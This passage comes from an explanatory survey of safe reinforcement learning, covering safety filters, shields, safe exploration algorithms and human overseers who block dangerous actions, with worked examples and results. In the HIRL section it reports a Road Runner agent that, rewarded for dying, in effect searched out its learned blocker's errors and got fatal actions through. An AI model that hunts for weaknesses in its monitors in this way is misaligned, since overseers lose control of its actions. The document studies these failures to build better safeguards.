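| Without monitors, extra disturbance | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitors prevented almost all crashes, but 96 per cent of the runs with an accurate model ended with the agent losing the car in front. The monitored agent was therefore a poor cruise control, although the agent without monitors was even worse at following steadily.

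Allowing any action after a mismatch with the model is risky for a real machine. A car whose brakes turned out to be weak would be free to accelerate towards a wall. Fulton and Platzer tried rewarding the agent for returning to situations that fit the model, which reduced the number of crashing states from 41 to 34 when the chance of a disturbance was 50 per cent. Switching to a cautious fallback, as in the Simplex architecture, would probably be better where one is available.

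The model monitor can also detect a fault too late. In the wall example, the car moves as the model predicts while it accelerates, so the monitor can detect the weak brakes only once the car uses them. By then, the car can no longer stop before the wall. Testing the brakes at a safe distance would reveal the fault earlier.

### Training with a filter in place

Cheng and colleagues were among the first to combine barrier functions with standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. In one simulated task, the algorithm had to balance a pendulum without letting it tilt more than 1 radian (about 57 degrees) from upright. They deliberately gave the filter a poor model, with the pendulum's mass and length both 40 per cent too high. The filter estimated the model's error from data (see the next section) and widened its safety margin to cover the remaining uncertainty. Its guarantee therefore holds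 only with a chosen probability.

With the filter, the pendulum never left the safe range during training, but it swung far outside when the same algorithms ran without the filter. The filtered agents also learned faster. Under the first policy, the pendulum hovered near the edge of the safe range because the filter made only the smallest necessary corrections. By the end of training, the agent kept the pendulum upright and the filter made no corrections.

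In the second task, the agent drove the fourth car in a line of five and had to save fuel while keeping at least 2 m from its neighbours. The filtered agents had no violations, but without the filter almost every trial included collisions, even late in training. One of the two learning algorithms never found a good policy for this task, with or without the filter, but the filter still kept the car safe. These results depend on a valid safe set, which Cheng and colleagues supplied. They acknowledge that computing one is difficult.

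Krasowski and colleagues compared three ways of handling an unsafe action. In the wall example, they would work like this when the agent tries to accelerate a second time:

- Action replacement works like a post-shield, with a random safe action or a fallback such as full braking.
- Action projection substitutes the closest safe action, which is braking at 2.1 m/s².
- Action masking works like a pre-shield, with a safe range from 2.1 to 5 m/s² of braking.

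The experiments used a pendulum and a simulated drone flying in a vertical plane, with five learning setups and ten training runs for each. All three methods used the same safe set, so differences in the quality of that set couldn't affect the comparison. No agent with a safeguard committed a violation, while the agents without one still committed violations after their learning had levelled off.

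On the drone task, action replacement earned the most reward on average and intervened much less often than projection. Although projection stays closer to the agent's choice, it puts the machine at the edge of what is safe, so the next set of safe actions is smaller. The car has the same problem after braking at 2.1 m/s², when full braking is its only safe option. Small rounding errors at the edge can also leave the optimisation without a solution. Krasowski and colleagues recommend projection mainly to people who already have a barrier function or a predictive filter.

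Masking worked well when the agent had a short list of actions. For continuous actions, the paper's version squeezes the agent's full range of choices into the safe range, but it requires both ranges to have the same centre. The car's full range runs from braking at 5 m/s² to accelerating at 2 m/s², so its centre is braking at 1.5 m/s². That action is unsafe at the second step, so the method could not be used there.

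Deducting a fixed penalty each time the filter intervened gave the best results, and agents trained this way earned more reward than the average of those trained without a safeguard. Crediting the reward to the action the machine carried out, instead of the one the agent chose, helped with projection but made replacement worse. The effect was clearest with PPO, which is designed to learn from data generated by the agent's current policy. Both tasks were small, and Krasowski and colleagues caution that the ranking might differ on more complex ones.

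### Recent filters and larger machines

*CBF-RL* (2025) examined what happens when designers remove the filter after training. It compared four agents on a simulated navigation task: one with a barrier-function filter, one with extra rewards for safe behaviour, one with both and one with neither. The two agents with a filter learned quickly and stayed safe throughout training. The agent trained with only the filter did much worse once it was removed. In one example from more than 1,000 random test environments, only the agent trained with both the filter and the rewards reached its goal without the filter.

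*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) instead keeps the same filter during training and use. The filter corrects the agent while it learns, so the agent can find strategies that rarely trigger corrections. A neural network estimates whether an action is safe, so the filter doesn't have to compute the exact safe set. The filter searches for the closest action that the network accepts, and if it finds none within a fixed number of steps, a learned fallback policy takes over. The method can handle machines too complicated for exact calculation, but a mistake by the network can let an unsafe action through.

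*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) measured this difference on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium. One filter used rollouts, checking actions by simulating what would happen next. With this filter, the agent had no violations in training, and its final reward matched or exceeded that of CPO and an ordinary learning algorithm. A second filter, which relied on a neural network's estimate of safety, greatly reduced violations but did not eliminate them. Rollouts, like shields, depend on an accurate model.

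Most of the evidence for safety filters comes from simulation. Only a few of the 47 studies that Krasowski and colleagues collected included physical machines, among them two with robot arms and one with a small racing car. Researchers can deliberately add errors to a simulated model, as Cheng and colleagues did with the pendulum, but a physical test can also expose errors that nobody thought to include.

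## Staying safe while the environment is still unknown

Shields and safety filters need a model of the environment before training starts. Without one, the agent could learn a model by acting, but it might have to try the actions that the model should rule out. For example, the staircase robot could find out whether the floor at the top of the stairs is slippery by driving onto it, but it might slip and fall down the stairs.

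An agent can avoid this problem if it starts with enough knowledge to choose a few safe experiments, then uses their results to justify slightly bolder ones. Researchers have used several kinds of starting knowledge:

- a region that the designers already know is safe
- a limit on how fast safety can change from one place to the next
- a policy that is safe but not very good
- recorded data or a simulator

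Safety guarantees for an unknown environment are usually weaker than those of a shield with a correct model. Most hold with high probability instead of certainty, and several limit only the average amount of unsafe behaviour.

### Expanding a safe region

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues presented SafeOpt in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015). The algorithm searches for the best setting of a system without trying harmful ones. It needs at least one safe setting to start from and a Lipschitz constant L, which is an upper limit on how fast safety can change as the setting changes.

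Suppose a doctor is adjusting the current in a spinal stimulator. At 1.0 milliamp (mA), the patient's comfort is 0.6 points above the lowest acceptable level. If comfort can change by at most 2 points per mA, the current would have to change by at least 0.3 mA to use up that margin. Every current from 0.7 to 1.3 mA is therefore safe, although the doctor has tried only one.

In general, a measurement at setting x certifies another setting x′ if

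$$\ell(x) - L\,|x - x'| \ge 0$$

where ℓ(x) is the lowest plausible safety margin at x. Measurements are noisy, so SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a range of uncertainty for every setting, tried or untried. If the margin of 0.6 could really be as low as 0.5, the safe region extends only 0.25 mA in each direction.

SafeOpt then repeats four steps, which *A Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Approach to Safe Controller Design* (2023) sets out in more detail:

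1. Update the Gaussian process with the latest measurement.
2. Certify every setting that passes the test above.
3. Among the certified settings, find those that might be the best and those that might enlarge the safe region if measured.
4. Try whichever of these has the widest range of uncertainty.

If the margin at 1.3 mA turns out to be 0.4 points, the safe region grows to 1.5 mA, but if the margin is 0.1, it grows only to 1.35 mA, so the steps shrink as the current approaches the patient's limit. SafeOpt cannot jump across an uncomfortable range to a comfortable one beyond it, so it aims for the best setting in the largest safe region it can reach from where it starts, as *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) explains. Sui and colleagues proved that SafeOpt converges to such an optimum and tested it on film recommendations and therapeutic spinal cord stimulation.

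### When the slope bound is wrong

If comfort actually falls by 3 points per mA, the margin at 1.3 mA is 0.6 − 0.9, or −0.3. Currents above 1.2 mA are then unsafe, but SafeOpt has certified everything up to 1.3 mA. It may well try 1.3 mA next, because the most uncertain settings are usually at the edge of the certified region. The error can't be detected from the calculation before the patient feels the effect.

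A cautious designer could choose a much higher bound. With L at 20, the first measurement certifies only 0.03 mA in each direction as safe, so exploration becomes very slow. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) notes that a worst-case bound is typically too large for the safe region to grow. According to *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018), L may be hard to estimate accurately in real applications.

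Some popular versions of SafeOpt therefore do without L, as *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) points out. One of them, from *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), accepts a setting if the lower end of the Gaussian process's range is above the safety threshold. But a Gaussian process needs its own assumption about how similar neighbouring settings are, given by a function called a kernel. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) notes that many common kernels imply a slope limit with high probability. Picking too smooth a kernel can therefore be the same mistake as setting L too low, and it will be harder to notice.

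The staircase has no useful slope bound. The robot is safe on one square and falls on the next, so a signal that records only falls changes abruptly. The designers would need a signal that worsens gradually, such as distance from the edge, but they would already have to know about the stairs to choose it.

### From settings to states

The doctor can change the current directly from 1.0 to 1.3 mA, but a robot measuring the floor at some spot has to get there safely and be able to leave again. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) adds this requirement to the slope-bound method. The agent may take measurements only in places it can reach and return from without leaving the certified region.

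Felix Berkenkamp and colleagues extended the idea to reinforcement learning with continuous states in 2017, using Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function gives each state a value, similar to energy, that falls at every step under a suitable controller, so a machine that starts below a certain value stays below it. When the model is uncertain, the agent can trust only the region where the value falls under every plausible version of the model. Data collected inside that region reduce the uncertainty, and the region can then grow.

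Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) write in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that this method guarantees both safety and optimality but has two practical limits. Someone has to reset the system by hand at every time step, and the calculation divides the state space into a grid, which has the drawbacks described in the previous section.

### Starting from a safe but mediocre policy

Wendl and colleagues' algorithm, SOOPER, starts from a policy that is already safe but too cautious to perform well. Designers can train such a policy in a simulator or from recorded data. SOOPER lets a less cautious policy control the machine and switches to the safe one before the predicted cost gets too high.

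At each step, the machine adds three numbers: the cost so far in the episode, the predicted future cost of taking the proposed action and then following the cautious policy, and a penalty for the model's uncertainty along that predicted path. If the total is below the limit d, the machine takes the proposed action. Otherwise, it takes the cautious policy's action instead.

Suppose a car may have an average cost of 10 per episode and has used up 4. It proposes a shortcut between two obstacles. The model predicts a further cost of 3, but it has little data about the shortcut, so the surcharge is 4. The total is 11, and the cautious policy takes over. After more driving nearby, the surcharge falls to 2, the total is 9, and the car may try the shortcut. (The real calculation also discounts later costs.)

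The ambitious policy trains inside the learned model, where mistakes do no harm. A simulated episode ends whenever the cautious policy would take over, and the ambitious policy then receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would have collected. It therefore learns to avoid triggering the takeover if it can safely collect more reward on its own. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages it to collect data that will widen the range of permitted behaviour.

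Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode of training. The proof needs several assumptions:

- The cautious policy meets the limit under every model that is plausible before training.
- The dynamics, rewards and costs have known slope bounds.
- The dynamics are smooth enough, in a technical sense, for the agent to generalise from limited data.
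- Random disturbances follow a normal distribution.
- The model's stated uncertainty covers the truth.

The limit applies to expected cost, so a single episode can exceed it. Wendl and colleagues list stricter constraints on particular states as future work.

The tested version of SOOPER uses a group of neural networks and measures uncertainty by how much their predictions disagree. This is a reasonable estimate, but the proof applies only if the estimated range contains the true dynamics. On five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those the cautious policy had trained on, SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training. This result is based on averages over 128 runs, which can hide a run that exceeded the limit. SOOPER earned about as much reward as, or more than, the competing methods that also stayed within the limit.

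In another experiment, a real remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal behind three tyres while making 60 decisions a second. The cautious policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics. The simulator may not exactly reproduce the real car's delays and random variation. Over five training runs, the car stayed within the cost limit throughout and ended up earning roughly twice the reward of the cautious policy.

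Recorded data can replace the simulator. In one test, Wendl and colleagues trained the cautious policy on 2 million recorded steps from a Safety Gym task. Collisions in those recordings were harmless because they were simulated, but someone would have to collect data from a real robot safely.

One way to stay safe in an unknown environment is to record only safe behaviour and have a program infer what the people or controllers were avoiding. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) tests such a method on five simulated tasks. The method had 35 to 97 per cent fewer violations than an earlier one, but it did not eliminate them. Safe recordings show where people went, but the places they didn't go may have been dangerous or merely out of the way.

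### Shields for uncertain probabilities

A shield can also account for uncertainty about the model. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) replace each unknown transition probability with an interval calculated from samples. Their shield then assumes the probabilities within those intervals that are worst for safety.

Suppose the robot has moved north from a certain square 100 times without sliding down the stairs. The simplest estimate of the risk is zero, but the true risk could be higher. If the model contains 1,000 unknown probabilities, and the intervals estimated for them must all contain the true values at once with 95 per cent confidence, each interval has to be set very cautiously. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give a formula for calculating the limits of each interval.

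| Trials without a fall | Simplest estimate of the risk | Upper limit used by the robust shield |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 1.1% |
| 20,000 | 0% | 0.05% |

If the designers accept a 5 per cent risk, the robust shield cannot rely on this move until the robot has made it about 200 times without falling. A shield based on the simplest estimate would allow it after one success.

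Unlike a fixed threshold per decision, the robust shield also limits the total risk in an episode. The agent starts with a risk budget and divides it among the possible outcomes of each action. In the example with two corridors and a 50 per cent limit, it could assign the whole budget to the left corridor before the coin toss. This gives the shield the missing information about what the agent would have done in the other corridor.

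Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the true probabilities lie inside the intervals, every policy the shield permits meets the risk limit, including during training. In their experiments, they chose the intervals so that this condition holds with 95 per cent confidence, and the guarantee does not apply in the other 5 per cent of cases.

Sampling alone cannot prove that a transition never happens. The method therefore requires prior knowledge of either which transitions are possible or the smallest probability a possible transition can have. It could completely miss a hazard rarer than that minimum.

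The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and a Pacman game. The robust shields met the required safety level, while shields based on the simplest estimates often did not when the number of samples was small or moderate. With too few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no robust shield existed. More samples made the robust shields less restrictive, and their rewards approached those of a shield with an exact model. The safety figures come from only 15 evaluation episodes at a time, which is too few to measure a failure rate of a few per cent very precisely.

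All the samples came from a simulator, with up to 20,000 for each combination of state and action. On a landing with 100 squares and four directions, that would be up to 8 million moves, including up to 20,000 steps east from the top of the stairs. Collecting the samples on a real robot would cause the accidents that the shield is supposed to prevent.

The agents also trained in the simulator. The results therefore show that a shield can be safe despite errors from limited sampling, but not that it would be safe on a machine whose behaviour differs from the simulation. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also allow data from earlier runs of the real system. Using that data would remove the mismatch, but the guarantee would begin only after those runs, which would need their own protection.

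### What RECREG guarantees from the first step

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) combines a task policy that pursues reward with a backup policy that learns to avoid violations. A shield checks each action the task policy proposes. If taking that action would make the risk of a violation too high, even with the backup policy taking over afterwards, the backup policy acts instead. The risks permitted at each step add up to no more than the limit for the episode.

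This works only if the shield can calculate the risks correctly. RECREG has three modes, which differ in how they do so.

| Mode | Source of the risk estimates | When the safety guarantee begins |
|---|---|---|
| EXACT | Transition probabilities known in advance | At the first step |
| MODELBASED | Probabilities estimated from the agent's experience | After enough visits to every combination of state and action |
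| MODELFREE | Risks learned directly, without a model | Once learning has converged |

Only EXACT claims safety from the first step, and that claim assumes the designers already know the environment. Even then, the guarantee allows a small chance of a violation in each episode.

The number of visits that MODELBASED needs is of the order of

$$\left(\frac{H}{\epsilon}\right)^2 |S| \,\log\frac{|A||S|}{\delta}$$

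for each combination of state and action. H is the number of steps within which a dangerous action must reveal its danger, ε is slightly below the risk permitted at one step, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the permitted chance of error. With 20 steps, a risk of 0.25 per cent per step, 100 squares, four directions and a δ of 5 per cent, the formula gives more than 50 billion visits, ignoring its constant factor. The robot would have to make that many attempts at stepping east from the top of the stairs before the theorem applied. Bounds of this kind are often far too pessimistic, so the shield may become useful much earlier, but then there is no proof.

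MODELFREE has the same difficulty as the Q-learning robot if its risk table starts at zero. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that the shield may allow unsafe actions early in learning. Once the shield rejects an action, their algorithm gives that action a value of zero, so the reward it earned earlier doesn't lead the task policy to keep proposing it.

On small simulated tasks, the modes that learn from experience met the required safety level in almost all cases, and the exceptions were mostly in larger environments. These figures are averages over the last 100 episodes of training in ten runs, so they are evidence that the agents learned to be safe, but they leave out violations from earlier in training. Goodall and Belardinelli also built a neural-network version for more complex tasks such as Seaquest. It had a low violation rate and got more reward than the methods they compared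 it with, but its guarantee depends on how accurate the learned model is.

### What recent theorems mean by zero violation

Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove "zero constraint violation" for an agent with several goals, such as speed and low energy use. A violation here means that a policy's expected cost, over an episode or at a single step, exceeds a limit, so an accident does not necessarily count as one.

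The algorithm needs a policy whose expected cost is strictly below the limit. At the start of each episode, it chooses at random between this safe policy and a new one. It sets the odds so that the average cost stays within the limit even if the new policy's expected cost is the highest the data allow.

Suppose an episode has 100 steps, the limit is an average of 10 unsafe steps, and the safe policy averages 4. At first the new policy simply acts at random, and for all the algorithm knows, every step could be unsafe. The algorithm therefore runs the safe policy with probability 93.75 per cent and the random one with probability 6.25 per cent:

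$$0.9375 \times 4 + 0.0625 \times 100 = 10$$

An agent can be safe by the theorem's standard and still have a one in sixteen chance of acting completely at random in its first episode. The designers cannot prevent this by setting the cost limit to zero, because the safe policy's cost has to be below the limit and costs cannot be negative. To keep a robot off the stairs, they would still need a shield or a person standing at the top.

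Under these conditions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the guarantee holds for every policy the agent runs, from the first episode to the last, so δ doesn't grow with longer training. Li and colleagues also prove a result for the case where the agent knows less at the start.

| Known before training | Guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ |
|---|---|
| A safe policy and its expected cost | Every policy meets the limit |
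| A safe policy, but not its cost | Every policy meets the limit; the agent first runs the safe policy repeatedly to measure its cost |
| Only that a safe policy exists | Total violation has a fixed upper bound; every policy meets the limit once the agent has found a safe one |

In the last case, Li and colleagues call the total violation constant because it does not grow with the length of training, but it can still be very large. The bound on the number of episodes needed to find a safe policy grows with the fourth power of the episode length and the square of the number of states. With 100-step episodes, 100 states, four actions and the limit above, the bound is about 100 billion episodes, before constants and logarithmic factors. This is a worst-case figure, but the theorem does not rule out violations in any of those episodes.

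*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for agents that learn from people's judgments, including language models. The agent is trained to be helpful while keeping its average harmlessness above a threshold. It has to start from a policy whose average harmlessness already exceeds that threshold by some margin.

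The algorithm adds the logarithm of the policy's margin from the safety threshold to the quantity it maximises. As the margin approaches zero, the logarithm falls without limit, which pushes the policy away from the threshold. The push is ten times stronger at a margin of 0.01 than at 0.1. The algorithm also uses a deliberately low estimate of the margin to keep each update too small to cross the threshold.

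To find out which changes would help, the algorithm also runs slightly altered copies of the policy, and people compare the results. Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, these copies also meet the threshold. Checking only the main policy could miss harm done by the copies. The threshold again applies to an average, so individual answers can be harmful, and people judge them only after the model has produced them.

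The number of human judgments the proof requires is of the order of

$$\epsilon^{-8} + d^5\,\epsilon^{-7}$$

where d is the number of adjustable parameters in the policy and ε is how close the final policy has to be to the best one. With ten parameters and an ε of 0.1, this is about a trillion judgments, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. Large language models have billions of parameters. Chen and colleagues did try the method on a language-model task as well as a synthetic one. It stayed above the threshold throughout training, while a Lagrangian-type method repeatedly fell below it but came closer to the best achievable reward.

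## Having a person block dangerous actions

Every safeguard described so far needs advance knowledge in a form a program can use, such as a rule, a model or a policy that is already safe. A human overseer needs none of these but has to watch every action, and an agent may take millions of actions while it learns.

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch for dangerous actions and block them for a few hours, then trained a program to take over. Their method, human intervention reinforcement learning (HIRL), needs no written definition of a catastrophe, because the overseer decides what counts as one.

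### From overseer to blocker

While the person is watching, every step of training follows the same routine:

1. The agent proposes an action, and nothing happens until the overseer has looked at it.
2. If the action would be catastrophic, the overseer sends a safe one to the environment instead. Otherwise, the agent's own action goes ahead.
3. After a block, the agent receives a penalty in place of the reward, so it should propose that action less often.
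4. The computer records the state, the proposed action and whether the overseer blocked it.

The record of the overseer's decisions is used to train a blocker, a classifier that predicts whether the overseer would block a given action in a given state. The overseer keeps watching until the blocker does well on decisions left out of its training data. After that, the blocker checks every action and the overseer can stop watching.

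The blocker gives each proposed action a score between 0 and 1 and stops the action if the score is above a threshold. Stopping a harmless action only slows learning, while allowing a catastrophic one defeats the purpose of the method. Saunders and colleagues therefore aimed to miss nothing. They suggest starting with a very low threshold, which blocks many harmless actions, and raising it only until the agent is able to learn the task. (A later section covers the choice of threshold in more detail.)

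A blocker does the same job as a post-shield, but its rule comes from examples instead of a specification, and there is no proof that it will stop every mistake.

The blocker also has to stay in place permanently, because the agent may keep exploring at random, and it may forget what it learned about danger, as the experiments below show.

### Mistakes that a last-second block can prevent

The overseer sees one proposed action at a time, so blocking works best for accidents that can still be prevented at the last moment, which Saunders and colleagues call locally avoidable. A robot's fall down the stairs is an example if the landing is dry, because the overseer can wait until the robot is about to go over the edge. If the top square is slippery, the overseer must know this and stop the robot one move earlier.

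Some catastrophes are caused by mistakes made long before them. In Pong, a player who is about to lose a point often made the decisive error hundreds of frames earlier. To prevent such a catastrophe, the overseer would have to work out its distant causes. A shield does this by searching backwards through a model. Saunders and colleagues used only locally avoidable catastrophes, which can be prevented just before they happen, so their overseers didn't need any skill at the games.

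The environment must also be slow enough for a person to react. The researchers could slow down a video game, which isn't possible with a physical system like a falling drone. Many computer tasks can also be slowed down, but the agent may then take too long to learn.

### The Atari experiments

Saunders and colleagues tested HIRL on three Atari games. The events they called catastrophes had no consequences outside the experiment, but were specific enough for the overseers to know what to prevent.

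| Game | Event treated as a catastrophe | Fallback when the blocker stops an action | Result with the blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | Move up | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own defensive barriers | Make the same move without firing | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | Choose again | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 |

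Two of the researchers acted as overseers for the first 4.5 hours of training, with the game slowed down. The blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. Agents that trained without oversight had more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

In Pong and Space Invaders, the protected agents also learned to play well. The Pong blocker worked for agents it had not been trained on, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. That is a demanding test, but the catastrophe was very simple because it depended only on the paddle's position.

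The Road Runner result is a fiftyfold improvement, but it falls well short of the aim. At 0.0001 deaths per frame, the agent would still die about a thousand times in ten million frames. The blockers were small image classifiers from 2017, so the reasons for the failures are more useful than these exact rates, which are a poor guide to what a current classifier could achieve.

### Cases the blocker misjudged

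An early version of the Road Runner blocker kept deaths rare for most of the run. After 16 million frames, the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight.

Because of a quirk in the scoring, an agent can earn more points by dying on the first level and repeating part of it than by moving on. The blocker stopped the usual ways of doing this, but the agent kept exploring and eventually reached a situation that looked different from the blocker's training examples. The blocker let a fatal action through, the agent's score went up, and the learning algorithm made the same behaviour more likely.

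An agent that earns reward from a catastrophe is in effect searching for the blocker's errors, although nobody designed it to. The blocker can score well on recorded decisions and still have such errors, because those decisions come from the early period when the person was watching. As the agent learns, it reaches new situations and the record becomes less representative.

Saunders and colleagues rechecked the 20,000 frames of training data and found mistakes in the labels. They spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained the blocker, and the death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. The blocker's earlier mistakes were probably due more to wrong labels than to a shortage of labels.

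Even correct labels don't cover situations the overseer never saw. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the overseer back for further periods of oversight as the agent's behaviour changes. Designers can also look for rewards that encourage the agent to cause a catastrophe and remove them before training.

### Why a penalty alone failed

HIRL both blocks dangerous actions and penalises them. To test whether the penalty alone was enough, Saunders and colleagues trained other agents with a person blocking dangerous actions only at first. After that, the agents were still penalised for these actions, but no one blocked them.

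In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the highest total reward available in an episode, so an agent could never gain overall by causing a catastrophe. In Space Invaders, the learning algorithm capped the size of every reward and penalty, so the penalty could not be that large. The agents had far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but in all three games the rate seemed to settle above zero.

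The staircase robot also kept falling, but its table preserved the low value for stepping east. An agent that uses a neural network can lose this information because the same numbers, the network's weights, produce its estimates for every state. Once the agent stops having accidents, its training data contain fewer and fewer of them, and updates for other situations can gradually change its estimate for the dangerous one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. "Catastrophic" describes how badly the network forgets, and the term also covers the loss of harmless knowledge.

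Saunders and colleagues checked whether random choices or forgetting explained the repeated mistakes in Pong. They counted how often a trained agent attempted a catastrophic action while the blocker was in place to stop it. The table gives the average number of attempts per episode.

| How the agent chose its actions | Learning continued | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, using the policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
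| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not reduce the agent's attempts at catastrophic actions while learning continued, but switching off learning reduced them sharply. This strongly suggests that the agent was forgetting. Even after it had mastered Pong, the probability its network gave to a catastrophic action kept changing, ranging from one in a billion to 30 per cent.

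*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) had already described this problem in deep Q-networks, which replace Q-learning's table with a neural network. The network usually trains on a store of the agent's recent experiences. Once the last accident drops out of the store, nothing in the data keeps the value of the dangerous action low. Storing everything only delays the problem, because accidents become a tiny share of the data.

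A deep Q-network can forget how to avoid a catastrophe, even in a very simple game. In one such game, a player on a hill earns more reward the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes too far to the right. A good player only needs to move left above a certain height and right below it. The deep Q-network soon learned to avoid falling. With more training, its policy deteriorated until it moved right everywhere, and the player fell again.

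Their remedy, intrinsic fear, trains a second network to estimate the probability F(s) that state s will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps. This network has its own permanent store of dangerous states, which supplies half of its training examples. The agent then learns from the target

$$r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s')$$

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The agent now loses value as it approaches danger, and the second network keeps its examples of danger however rare accidents become.

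In the hill game, all the agents with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. They had five steps of warning. When the task was balancing a pole on a cart, five steps was too few because the pole could often not be saved by then, and twenty worked better. In the Atari game Asteroids, agents had fewer catastrophes, but in Seaquest they scored more points while dying about as often.

The second network in intrinsic fear learns only from accidents that have happened, so it reduces repeat accidents but can't prevent the first. A HIRL blocker also learns to recognize danger separately from the agent, but it learns from dangerous actions that a person stopped.

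### How many hours the overseer has to watch

To collect enough examples, the overseer must wait for the agent to attempt enough catastrophes. Saunders and colleagues express the total watching time C as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs for each observation, ρ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of attempted catastrophes that the blocker needs as examples.

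In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe once every 166 observations, and the blocker needed 120 examples:

$$0.8 \times 166 \times 120 = 15{,}936 \text{ seconds} \approx 4.4 \text{ hours}$$

The agent attempted catastrophes this often only because it had just started training. After 200,000 frames, it attempted about one catastrophe per 100,000 observations. If the person had started with an agent at that stage, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days.

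| Observations per attempted catastrophe | Watching time for 120 examples |
|---|---|
| 166 | 4.4 hours |
| 1,000 | 27 hours |
| 10,000 | 11 days |
| 100,000 | 111 days |

These are 24-hour days. In eight-hour shifts, the last row comes to 333 working days to train a classifier that keeps the paddle away from the bottom of the screen.

Overseeing a safer agent therefore takes more human time. The penalties add to this time because they teach the agent to stop producing the examples used to train the blocker. In Space Invaders, the agent learned to stay to the left of the leftmost barrier, where it received no penalties, and rarely went near the other two. Saunders and colleagues estimated that collecting examples from all three would have taken about 70 hours. They avoided this by starting some episodes in the middle or on the right of the screen.

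Dangers that the agent reaches late in training are even harder to handle. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent of that time might have needed 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges it could fall from. At 0.8 seconds per frame, a person would have had to watch nonstop for two and a half years. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their version of HIRL would not scale to such games, let alone to more varied environments.

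The formula also shows where designers can save time. A classifier that learns from fewer examples reduces $N_{\text{cat}}$. An agent that deliberately looks for catastrophes early on, while the person is there to stop them, reduces ρ. There is less room to reduce $t_{\text{human}}$, since people need at least a tenth of a second per observation. The person could also take breaks while the agent is far from danger, but this requires a way to decide when to call them back, which the next section covers.

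### Using a learned model to reduce the watching time

*Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) combines a blocker with an agent that plans ahead. The agent moves at random for its first 50 episodes, which provides data for training a neural network to predict the next state and reward. For the next 150 episodes, it uses the network to predict the reward of many random action sequences and takes the first action of the best one. Successful runs from this period then give a head start to an ordinary learning agent, which trains for another 1,000 episodes.

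In the method of Prakash and colleagues, a person blocks unsafe actions for the first 25 episodes, or up to 1,000 steps, before the blocker takes over. They don't report how long this takes, but at the 0.8 seconds per decision measured in Pong, 1,000 steps would take about 13 minutes.

They tested the method on two small grid worlds, one with squares on fire and one with an island surrounded by water. The table shows how many times each agent entered a catastrophic square during training.

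| Agent | Fire squares | Water squares |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no blocker | 162 | 188 |
| Ordinary agent with blocker | 54 | 157 |
| Planning agent, no blocker | 49 | 100 |
| Planning agent with blocker | 7 | 22 |

The planning agent gave the blocker a better mix of examples to learn from. On the island, a blocker trained on 1,000 steps from the planning agent agreed with the person on 89 per cent of test decisions, compared with 78 per cent for one trained on the ordinary agent's steps. The planning agent also learned to stay out of danger sooner, so it relied less on the blocker.

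That better blocker caught every unsafe action in its test set, but the agent still ended up in the water 22 times. The test set probably lacked some situations the agent later encountered. Prakash and colleagues used a blocker that was not yet fully accurate to make differences between the methods visible. After 2,000 steps of human oversight, the blocker made no errors on the test set, but the researchers did not report how many catastrophes occurred with that version. Both worlds were tiny, and a model of a real building would be much harder to learn.

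### Corrections that also teach the agent

When a HIRL overseer blocks an action, the agent learns only that the action was wrong. In several later methods, the overseer takes control, as a driving instructor might take the wheel, and shows the agent what to do instead. The agent trains on these corrections, so it should need fewer of them.

In *HG-DAgger* (2018), Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues applied this idea to a car that had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. The method is a form of imitation learning, in which the program copies a person's actions and receives no reward. The expert first supplies 10,000 examples by driving normally. The program then drives, and the expert takes over whenever the car gets into danger, steers it back to safety and presses a button to return control. From this stage, only the expert's recovery driving is added to the training data. There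 were five rounds of about 2,000 examples each, though the last needed fewer because the program rarely got into danger by then.

The expert has full control during each correction. In DAgger, an earlier method, control switches randomly between the expert and the program from step to step. Kelly and colleagues argue that this makes the controls seem sluggish to the expert, who then drives less naturally and provides worse examples.

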